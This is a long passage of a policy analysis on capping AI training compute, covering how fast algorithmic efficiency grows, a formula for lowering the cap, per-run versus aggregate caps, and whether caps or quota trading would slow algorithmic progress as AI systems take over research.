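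Even that sixfold fall need not come from better training, because a developer can make each answer cheaper by training a smaller model on more data, which may use more training compute. Prices also fall at very different speeds for different results. According to Epoch AI, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, roughly a 750-fold drop. Gundlach's team arrived at their threefold figure by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware.

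### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token (a word or part of one), on a sample of OpenAI's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to the data for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

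That doesn't show that efficiency is growing seven times as fast, because loss depends on A × C and OpenAI's post gives no compute figures that would separate the two. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automated research. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the line reflects that accumulated research, and the decline should slow again. This explanation fits OpenAI's account well. In any case, nine months of data is too little to justify projecting the new slope forward.

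The conversion from loss to effective compute is also uncertain, because nobody knows Lmin. With k = 0.1, reducing loss from 0.90 to 0.80 requires about 3 times as much effective compute if Lmin is zero, but about 18 times as much if Lmin is 0.5. The shape of the curve is in some doubt too. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

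METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were gaining capabilities about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is not convinced that AI agents caused Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and before AI agents could help much with research. Anthropic may have made the same change a year later. On this reading, each company had one speedup, and a regulator that treated them as two successive doublings would expect progress four times as fast as the old trend, which neither company has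 achieved.

Epoch AI found the acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

None of these figures isolates A, but a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, comes closer. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports him as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. A per-run cap at that level would not have stopped them. Capabilities have therefore risen quickly without ever-larger training runs. This suggests that better methods and data explain much of the improvement, but it doesn't give a yearly rate.

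### Why one number cannot serve every developer

A rate based on loss leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Figures that IT之家 reproduces from the same post show how much this omission matters, using capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed.

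| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's data that its progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, so a regulator that tracked only loss would have recorded very little of that progress. Another problem with a loss-based rule is that limiting pre-training gives laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, a point that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes from Anthropic's post.

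Distillation makes the measured rate of efficiency improvement depend on which training runs the regulator counts. If a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to distill a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP into an equally good one, measured efficiency rises a hundredfold if the regulator counts only the second run, but not at all if it counts both. A startup that distills another developer's model will look extremely efficient, although it could not have got the result without that model.

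Measured efficiency also depends on the training data and the test task. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so a developer that trains on more code will do better on that test without necessarily improving elsewhere. OpenAI says the measure is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data it trained them on.

Finally, developers keep many of their best methods secret. METR's report on Anthropic has many passages blacked out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish saying that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. This worry is reasonable, but secrecy means that public estimates describe the methods that have leaked or that open developers use. The gap between those and the best private methods may be large and probably differs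 from company to company.

### What could a regulator measure?

A regulator could order reference training runs instead of relying on public estimates. Each developer would train models with its current methods, under observation, until they reached a set loss on text the developer had not seen. The regulator would compare the FLOP used with the FLOP that base-year methods needed. Runs of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would together use about 1 percent of a 10²⁶ quota, and comparing the three sizes would show whether the gain grows with scale. In the earlier example of a scale-dependent invention, a regulator that ran only the smallest test would find a 16-fold gain, when the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP is 100-fold.

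Volunteers already do something similar in the NanoGPT speedrun, competing to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time has dropped from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps, or roughly five- to sixfold a year. But the contest measures time, so participants also gain from code that keeps the chips busier without reducing the number of operations, which is what a regulator would have to count.

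It would also have to repeat the runs, because when METR set six AI models to work on the speedrun, the apparent gains of two of them turned out to be random noise. METR (2026) warns that its results are unrepresentative if a laboratory has already trained its model against the problem, and developers could similarly prepare for a reference run they knew about in advance. Deliberate underperformance is a bigger danger. If a high score leads to a smaller quota, a developer has an incentive to use last year's methods, which would make the measured rate too low.

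Audited logs would make this harder. An auditor could use a developer's records of compute and loss from real training runs to work out how much compute base-year methods would have needed to reach the same loss. Companies can produce this kind of data. In September, Anthropic published figures on how it divided its R&D compute during one week in July, partly to help relate compute to capability (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026).

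Losses from different companies are hard to compare, however, because each company splits text into tokens differently, and a model that predicts longer tokens tends to have a higher loss per token. Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure for its MAI-2 model, 0.819, only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead. That would remove the token problem but leave three sources of error: the unknown Lmin, the small number of large runs each year, and the need to extend the base-year curve to losses that base-year models never reached. Logs of pre-training loss also leave out reinforcement learning, even if companies report them honestly.

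*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability index by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, which is useful because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. With audited compute figures, a regulator could use the index to track how much compute developers need to reach a given score. This would probably overstate gains in training efficiency, since a model can also score better by thinking longer during the test, learning from another model's output, or practicing on similar questions. The regulator would also see an algorithmic improvement only after someone had trained a model with it.

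Reference runs will tend to underestimate the rate of improvement and a capability index will tend to overestimate it, so a regulator that used both would at least have a plausible range. That range would probably be wide. METR's interval for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3 times, even though METR had Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, data on unreleased models and interviews with Anthropic's researchers.

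## Does the cap have to fall, and how fast?

To hold capability constant, a regulator has to lower the cap as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises. At the historical rate of about threefold a year, that means cutting it by two thirds every year. If the regulator only wants to slow AI progress, it may be able to leave the cap alone or even raise it.

### A separate answer for each aim

A government that wants less physical compute has to lower the cap, because better algorithms won't reduce compute on their own. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that they lead laboratories to spend more on it, especially when the same innovations also improve the best models. To halve total compute in five years, the regulator would cut a binding cap by about 13 percent a year. This wouldn't do much to hold back capability, because effective compute would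 still grow 2.6-fold a year if efficiency tripled annually.

To keep the ceiling on effective compute constant, the cap has to fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency rises. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory for advanced AI and a ban on large training runs everywhere else, with the threshold for the ban lowered as algorithms improve.

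Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends an agreement to limit training compute for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. But if algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the limit stays level, the effective compute it allows will grow 243-fold over those five years.

But a cap doesn't have to start at today's level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is well below the compute used to train the largest models, partly to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. A cap that starts a hundred times below the dangerous level can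 stay unchanged for about four years if efficiency triples annually, but for only two if efficiency grows tenfold annually.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows where the dangerous level is. MIRI also imagines that the treaty would take effect in one to two years, and at the historical rate, efficiency gains would use up a factor of three to nine of the margin before then. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well. If those restrictions stopped efficiency from rising, the cap would not have to fall.

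### A formula for the cap

Four symbols are enough to describe the cap's path:

- C₀ is the cap in the base year, in FLOP.
- t is the number of years since then.
- g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year.
- r is the factor by which the regulator allows effective compute to grow each year.

Efficiency is 1 in the base year, so after t years it is g^t. The regulator wants effective compute to be C₀ × r^t by then. Effective compute is efficiency times physical compute, so the cap C(t) has to satisfy

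g^t × C(t) = C₀ × r^t

Dividing both sides by g^t gives

C(t) = C₀ × (r/g)^t

The cap falls if r is smaller than g, stays level if they are equal, and rises if r is larger. A constant ceiling means r = 1. The table shows illustrative paths from a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| g | r | Change in the cap each year | Cap after 3 years | Cap after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Falls by two thirds | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
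| 10 | 1 | Falls by nine tenths | 10²³ | 10²¹ |
| 3 | 1.5 | Halves | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3 | None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 4 | Rises by a third | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a similar formula to calculate how much effective compute a fixed budget provides over time. It multiplies the initial compute by (g_alg × g_h)^t, where g_alg is the yearly gain from algorithms and g_h is the yearly gain from hardware. A regulator that wrote its cap in dollars would have to divide it by both gains.

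A rising cap can still slow AI down. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. At those rates, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year without a cap, so any r below 15 slows that growth.

To choose r, a regulator could first decide how fast it is willing to let capabilities improve. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a line relating METR's time horizon to compute. With a slope of ½, the horizon would double roughly every six months at r = 15, every year at r = 4, and every three and a half years at r = 1.5. The formula treats g as independent of the cap, but in their model g depends on how much compute developers have for experiments.

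### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the regulator wants a constant ceiling of 10²⁶ and assumes that g is 3, but it is really 10. After three years the regulator has cut the cap to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Efficiency has risen a thousandfold, so effective compute is 3.7 × 10²⁷, or 37 times the target. In general, effective compute differs from the target by a factor of

(true g ÷ assumed g)^t

The permitted growth r cancels out, so the error is equally large whether the target is a ceiling or a slower pace. Smaller mistakes also compound. If the regulator assumes that efficiency triples each year and it actually quadruples, effective compute is 2.4 times the target after three years and 4.2 times after five.

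If the regulator overestimates how fast algorithms improve, developers get too little compute. Suppose it assumes that efficiency grows tenfold a year, but the true rate is threefold. The cap after three years is then 10²³ FLOP, when 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have kept effective compute at the ceiling.

A cap that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. The regulator can raise a low cap, and the world gets the more capable models a few years late. It can cut a high cap 37-fold immediately, but by then developers may have trained the models the cap was supposed to prevent. Barnett argues that countries could probably never verify to one another that every copy of such a model was gone. A regulator that fears catastrophe therefore has good reason to use a value of g near the top of the plausible range. One that mainly wants a slower pace can use a middle value and correct it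 later.

Even a correct average rate of efficiency gains can mislead, because efficiency sometimes jumps. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If a similar invention added to the normal trend, effective compute would exceed the ceiling by the same factor until the regulator noticed.

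Progress can also speed up for longer. Because growth compounds, doubling its speed squares g, so a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models what happens as AI systems do more of AI research. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations, with compute and the number of human researchers held fixed. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. The 49 percent mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the inputs, so I would not read it as a forecast, but it is a strong argument against fixing one value of g for a decade.

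If g varies, the regulator can divide by total efficiency since the base year, A(t), instead of g^t:

C(t) = C₀ × r^t ÷ A(t)

For example, if efficiency grows by factors of 3, 4 and 6 in three successive years, A(t) is 72. To keep the ceiling constant, the cap should then be 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency had grown by a factor of 3 every year.

### Per-run and aggregate caps

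The formula works for both kinds of cap, but the symbols mean different things. For a per-run cap, C₀ is the largest permitted run, and g should be the efficiency growth of the most efficient developer, because that developer will reach the ceiling first. For an aggregate cap, C₀ is the total for all developers, and g is the growth of their average efficiency, weighted by how much compute each uses.

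In the earlier example of three companies with 50, 30 and 20 units, Company A doubled its efficiency and the others made no progress. A per-run cap would have to halve to keep Company A's best model at the old ceiling. Average efficiency has risen only to 1.5 times its old level, so the aggregate cap would have to fall from 100 units to 67, assuming the companies keep the same shares. Once the other two have copied A's methods, the aggregate cap would have to fall to 50 units.

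A per-run cap does not limit the number of runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that, by the end of 2028, 81 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 would exceed 10²⁵. If the number of full-size runs doubles every year, so does their total effective compute, even if the ceiling on each one stays fixed. An aggregate cap that falls at the same rate as the per-run cap always allows the same number of full-size runs. For example, a total of 10²⁷ FLOP allows ten runs of 10²⁶, and it still allows ten full-size runs after both caps have fallen by two thirds.

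An aggregate cap may take a while to reduce the largest run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a laboratory whose total compute is growing more slowly can keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share. The same could happen under a falling cap on R&D compute. Suppose a developer's final run takes 10 percent of its R&D compute, and the cap falls by two thirds a year. By raising that share to 30 percent and then 90 percent, the developer can keep the run at its original size for two years. If its methods become three times as efficient each year, the model trained after two years has nine times the effective compute of the original, although the developer's total effective compute has not changed. But the developer would have to give up most of its experiments, so few could keep this up for long.

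### Why a constant ceiling does not mean constant danger

The danger can still grow even if the regulator gets g right and holds the ceiling on effective training compute constant. One reason is that reaching the ceiling becomes cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish the performance effect of efficiency, where the same budget buys a better model, from the access effect, where more people can afford a model of a given quality. Lowering the cap offsets the performance effect for developers at the limit, but not the access effect.

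MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $1 million, so a run of 10²⁶ would cost roughly $100 million. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the same result would need 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP after five years, or about $400,000 of compute. If compute per dollar also doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips, the cost drops below $80,000. Far more groups could then train a model at the ceiling, and some of them would be careless or malicious.

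A training cap also leaves people free to run finished models for longer or in more copies. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and running it for longer can make it more capable. Users can also give an old model better tools or find new uses for it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators could allow a roughly tenfold safety buffer for improvements that developers make after pre-training. At g = 3, starting the cap ten times lower amounts to making about two years of cuts in advance.

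### The case against lowering the cap automatically

*Training Compute Thresholds* also argues that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold may need to fall. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, or if society gets better at managing the risks, the threshold could fall more slowly, stay level or even rise. This is a sound objection to insisting on r = 1, but "upper limit" seems too strong, because attackers may also become more numerous or gain more from AI than defenders do. The formula can accommodate either case. A regulator that sees society adapting can choose an r of 1.5 or 2, but still needs to know g to work out the cap.

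Another argument in the paper applies to reporting thresholds but not to caps. As training gets more efficient, more startups and academics can build models of a given capability, so regulators might raise a threshold to spare them the paperwork. Raising a cap for the same reason would let every developer train a more capable model.

A more serious objection is that setting the cap too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", as MIRI itself accepts. With r = 1, developers could still use better methods to train models of the old quality more cheaply, but not to train models beyond the ceiling. If more capable models would have led to new medicines, for example, patients would have to wait for them.

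Investors could lose money too. If a developer uses all its training chips in the base year and the cap falls by two thirds annually, it can use only a third of them for training after one year and a ninth after two. It could use the others to serve customers, but they may earn less that way. MIRI's draft treaty points out that countries have accepted such losses before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Governments owned those ships, though, and the treaty listed them by name. If the cap depends on future measurements of g, a company building a data center can't know how much of the center it will be allowed to use for training in three years. A fixed schedule would make planning easier but would lead to the errors described above.

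Compute may be a poor measure of risk, and the formula can't correct for that. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls compute a "very crude proxy" and recommends using it only to select models for closer examination. It advises against regulating by effective compute for now because effective compute is so hard to measure. A cap, however, uses compute to determine whether a developer may train a model at all. A regulator that follows the formula exactly could block a harmless model while allowing a more dangerous one that was trained on better data and stays under the limit.

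Nobody can test a model's capabilities before training it. This is a good reason to have a cap, and to lower it when there are signs that developers could soon train dangerous models, but it is a weaker reason to cut the cap by the same factor every year. A regulator worried mainly about harms it could repair might do better to test finished models and leave the cap unchanged.

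## Would a cap, or trading under it, change the speed of algorithmic progress?

A cap will probably slow algorithmic progress if it covers experiments, but it may leave progress unchanged or even speed it up if it covers only large training runs. The formula for a falling cap took the yearly efficiency factor, g, as given, but g partly depends on how much compute the cap leaves for experiments.

### Fewer experiments, bigger rewards

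A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually tries it on small models and then on larger ones. With less compute, researchers can try fewer ideas and have to judge them from smaller models. They will drop some that would have worked at full scale.

A binding cap also makes saving compute more valuable. If a unit of compute costs $4 million to run and its quota costs another $6 million, a method that saves 25 units is worth $250 million to a developer, compared with $100 million without a cap. But if experiments need quota too, the compute for finding such a method also becomes two and a half times as expensive. The incentive is strongest under a cap that covers only final training runs, because experiments then cost no more than before. Developers could also run more experiments on chips that the cap prevents them from using for large runs.

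Trading increases the reward for saving compute for some companies and reduces it for others. Suppose an extra unit of quota is worth $2 million to Company A and $10 million to Company B. Without trading, each company gains that amount by saving a unit. If they can trade and the price settles at $6 million, saving a unit is worth $6 million to both. That is three times as much as before for A, but less for B, which can now buy quota instead of finding a better method. Trading therefore tends to speed up progress if the sellers are better than the buyers at finding more efficient algorithms, and to slow it if they are worse.

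### What past inventions cost

Many of the inventions behind today's models took little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, it adds up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including comparison runs. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, less than a millionth of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

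Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One method for spreading training across machines took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip.

By Barnett's count, a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

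The caps under discussion are far looser than that. The most expensive innovation on the list took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so all 36 would fit under even the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. An R&D cap of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year would allow nearly 800 projects of that size. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a regulator should expect g to stay at about 3. A cap strict enough to block half of the innovations would lower g to about 1.7 if all of them were equally valuable. They aren't, and the Transformer is among those that such a cap would have allowed.

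The dates in Barnett's table give some reason to doubt that innovations will keep needing so little compute. All eight innovations from 2024 took at least 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than GPT-2, so the GPT-2 cap would have blocked them all. Excluding innovations that took almost no FLOP, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. Some of the growth may have occurred only because researchers had more compute to use.

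The sample also has gaps because published papers leave out most failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that a method still helps at larger scale. The missing experiments make research appear to need less compute than it does, but researchers under a cap would also save compute by running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones sooner. The list excludes post-training and any methods that closed laboratories have kept to themselves, which may need more or less compute than the methods listed. A harder problem is that some inventions show most of their benefit only at large scale, as Gundlach's team found. A laboratory under a strict cap could have enough compute to test such an invention and still not notice how good it was.

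### A model in which progress depends on experiments

Whitfill and colleagues assume a much tighter link between compute and progress. Write X for the compute that developers spend on experiments. In the model, the yearly increase in efficiency is proportional to

A^(1−β) × X^λ

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A turns the increase into a growth rate, which is proportional to X^λ ÷ A^β. The growth rate can be steady only if A^β rises as fast as X^λ, so in the long run

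growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of X

with growth rates in logarithms. The paper cites an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95, which means that efficiency grows almost as fast as experiment compute.

If a cap stops experiment compute from growing, steady exponential progress in algorithms stops too. The table illustrates this with β set to 1 and λ to 0.95, starting from a point where efficiency triples each year.

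| Experiment compute | Efficiency after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.2-fold a year | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Grows 1.8-fold a year | 2.5 | 9.4 | 30 |
| Stays level | 2.1 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Falls as fast as efficiency rises | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

The last row describes a regulator that holds effective compute constant with a cap on all R&D. Each cut slows algorithmic progress, so the next cut can be smaller than it would otherwise need to be. After five years the cap is at 28 percent of its original level, whereas with g fixed at 3 it would have to be at 0.4 percent.

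Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach 50 percent reliability on month-long software tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. They would reach 80 percent reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If the returns to compute also diminish, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

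But the model assumes that compute limits research and that the supply of researchers, human or AI, does not. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The paper's test on the Llama and Qwen families supports the link from training compute to time horizon. It doesn't test the link from experiments to algorithms, which is what matters for g. Compute, capability and the number of researchers all grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, so that history can't show whether compute or researchers drove the progress.

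An appendix adds human researchers as an input, and gives them about two thirds of the weight. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50, but most of that slowdown comes from smaller training runs. If experiment compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year and staff 1.6-fold, algorithmic progress would slow by only about 28 percent. If compute were frozen, the growing staff alone would keep g at about 1.35.

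### Will compute still limit research when AI systems do it?

If AI systems take over much of the research, the supply of researchers could grow far faster than it has through hiring. Whether a cap would still slow progress depends on how well the AI systems' work can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more research work can make up for fewer experiments, but if it is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute soon contributes little.

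This table, also an illustration, shows research effort as a multiple of today's, with equal weight on labour and compute.

| | 100 times the labour | One tenth of the compute | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| σ = 2 | 30 | 0.43 | 27 |

If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, g would start at about 1.2 in the first row and 32 in the second with both changes. In the third row, no cap could fall fast enough to keep up with progress.

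The available estimates of σ cover almost this whole range. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories shifted strongly towards it, which gives an estimate of 2.58. If researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, however, the estimate is about zero, because those experiments became more expensive relative to wages and the laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on them.

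We can't tell from the data which reading is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Whitfill's later paper with Snodin and Becker puts final training at a tenth of all R&D compute, which would make the rest nine times as large as training. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate if the true ratio stayed constant, but the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the years.

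The best argument that compute will remain a bottleneck is that some ideas only work at scale. Calero gives the example of training models to reason, which would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2 however much compute researchers used. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, even brilliant AI researchers will spend their time waiting for results. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that a software-only explosion looks impossible in that case.

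Chan and colleagues doubt that experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and better researchers would presumably get better at it. They also cite estimates that returns to research effort are between 1.2 and 1.9. A value above 1 means that, once AI systems do all of the research, each improvement adds more research capacity than is needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the value stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. But this assumes that limited compute wouldn't slow research, which is the point in dispute. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks AI systems could find many of them at once, perhaps as early as 2027.

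A per-run cap weakens the bottleneck argument. If researchers need experiments near the size of the largest model, limiting that size reduces the compute each experiment needs. A developer with 10²⁷ FLOP for research can run ten experiments of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the regulator cuts the largest permitted run to 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer can run a hundred experiments of that size. With no limit on total R&D compute, the cut could raise g.

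An R&D cap has an advantage if AI systems do the research, because those systems run on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists inference compute as a possible bottleneck separate from experiments. A cap that counted compute for both would limit the number of AI researchers as well as what they could test, so a developer couldn't multiply its labour a hundredfold while its compute fell.

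The newest evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where METR attributes about 80 percent of a twofold speedup to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. It also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

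Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and counting this brings AI's share below half. His argument uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

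Doubling the pace of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can expand its experiments without making its final runs grow any faster. Under this formula, cutting R&D compute tenfold while labour stays the same slows progress 2.8-fold, which takes g from 3 to about 1.5. That is a plausible middle estimate for today, when AI systems mostly assist human researchers, but it could be much too low if AI labour grows a hundredfold.

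### Does scarcity lead to better algorithms?

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that innovated because compute was scarce. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Barnett lists 17 innovations in V3 and credits DeepSeek with 5 of them. Several save compute or memory, including a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token.

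Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so the count of five innovations may overstate DeepSeek's contribution. DeepSeek was also not short of compute by the standards of a strict cap, since three of the five innovations took more than 10²³ FLOP each. Every developer wants cheaper training, so DeepSeek might have found the same methods with unlimited chips, perhaps sooner. Still, the case shows that a laboratory with restricted hardware can stay close to the frontier in algorithms. Barnett similarly concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for it.

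Volunteers achieved the 33-fold speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun with even less compute. They used eight H100s, the same hardware as in Barnett's strict cap. However, they could borrow ideas from laboratories with far more compute, and the model they trained was very small. METR cautions that AI agents may do well on "toy" training problems yet be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms of a leading laboratory. Even on the toy problem, the two best agents it tested gained only about 1 and 1.5 percent, The Decoder reports.

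Emissions trading offers better statistics, though from a different industry. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) compared companies inside the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it. It found that the market raised low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by up to 10 percent, without reducing their other patenting. But *Innovation under cap-and-trade programs* (Taylor, 2012) found that in American markets for sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, patenting peaked before trading began and then declined, after permits turned out cheaper than companies had expected.

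Both results fit the idea that a high quota price encourages invention and a low one does not. The effect in Europe was modest, and patents are only a rough measure of progress. Power companies also didn't need permits to do research on cleaner technology, so their experience is better evidence about a cap on training runs than about one on R&D. If a compute cap made the logarithm of efficiency grow 10 percent faster, g would rise from 3 to about 3.35. A regulator that ignored this would find effective compute about 70 percent above its target after five years, a much smaller error than it could make by misjudging σ.

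### Capping research itself

Calero (June 2026) proposes limiting R&D compute to slow algorithmic progress directly, because research uses most of a developer's compute and produces most of its algorithmic advances. A hard cap would limit each company's total R&D compute per year. Below the cap, companies above a certain size would pay a tax on R&D compute, at a rate that rises with use. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model.

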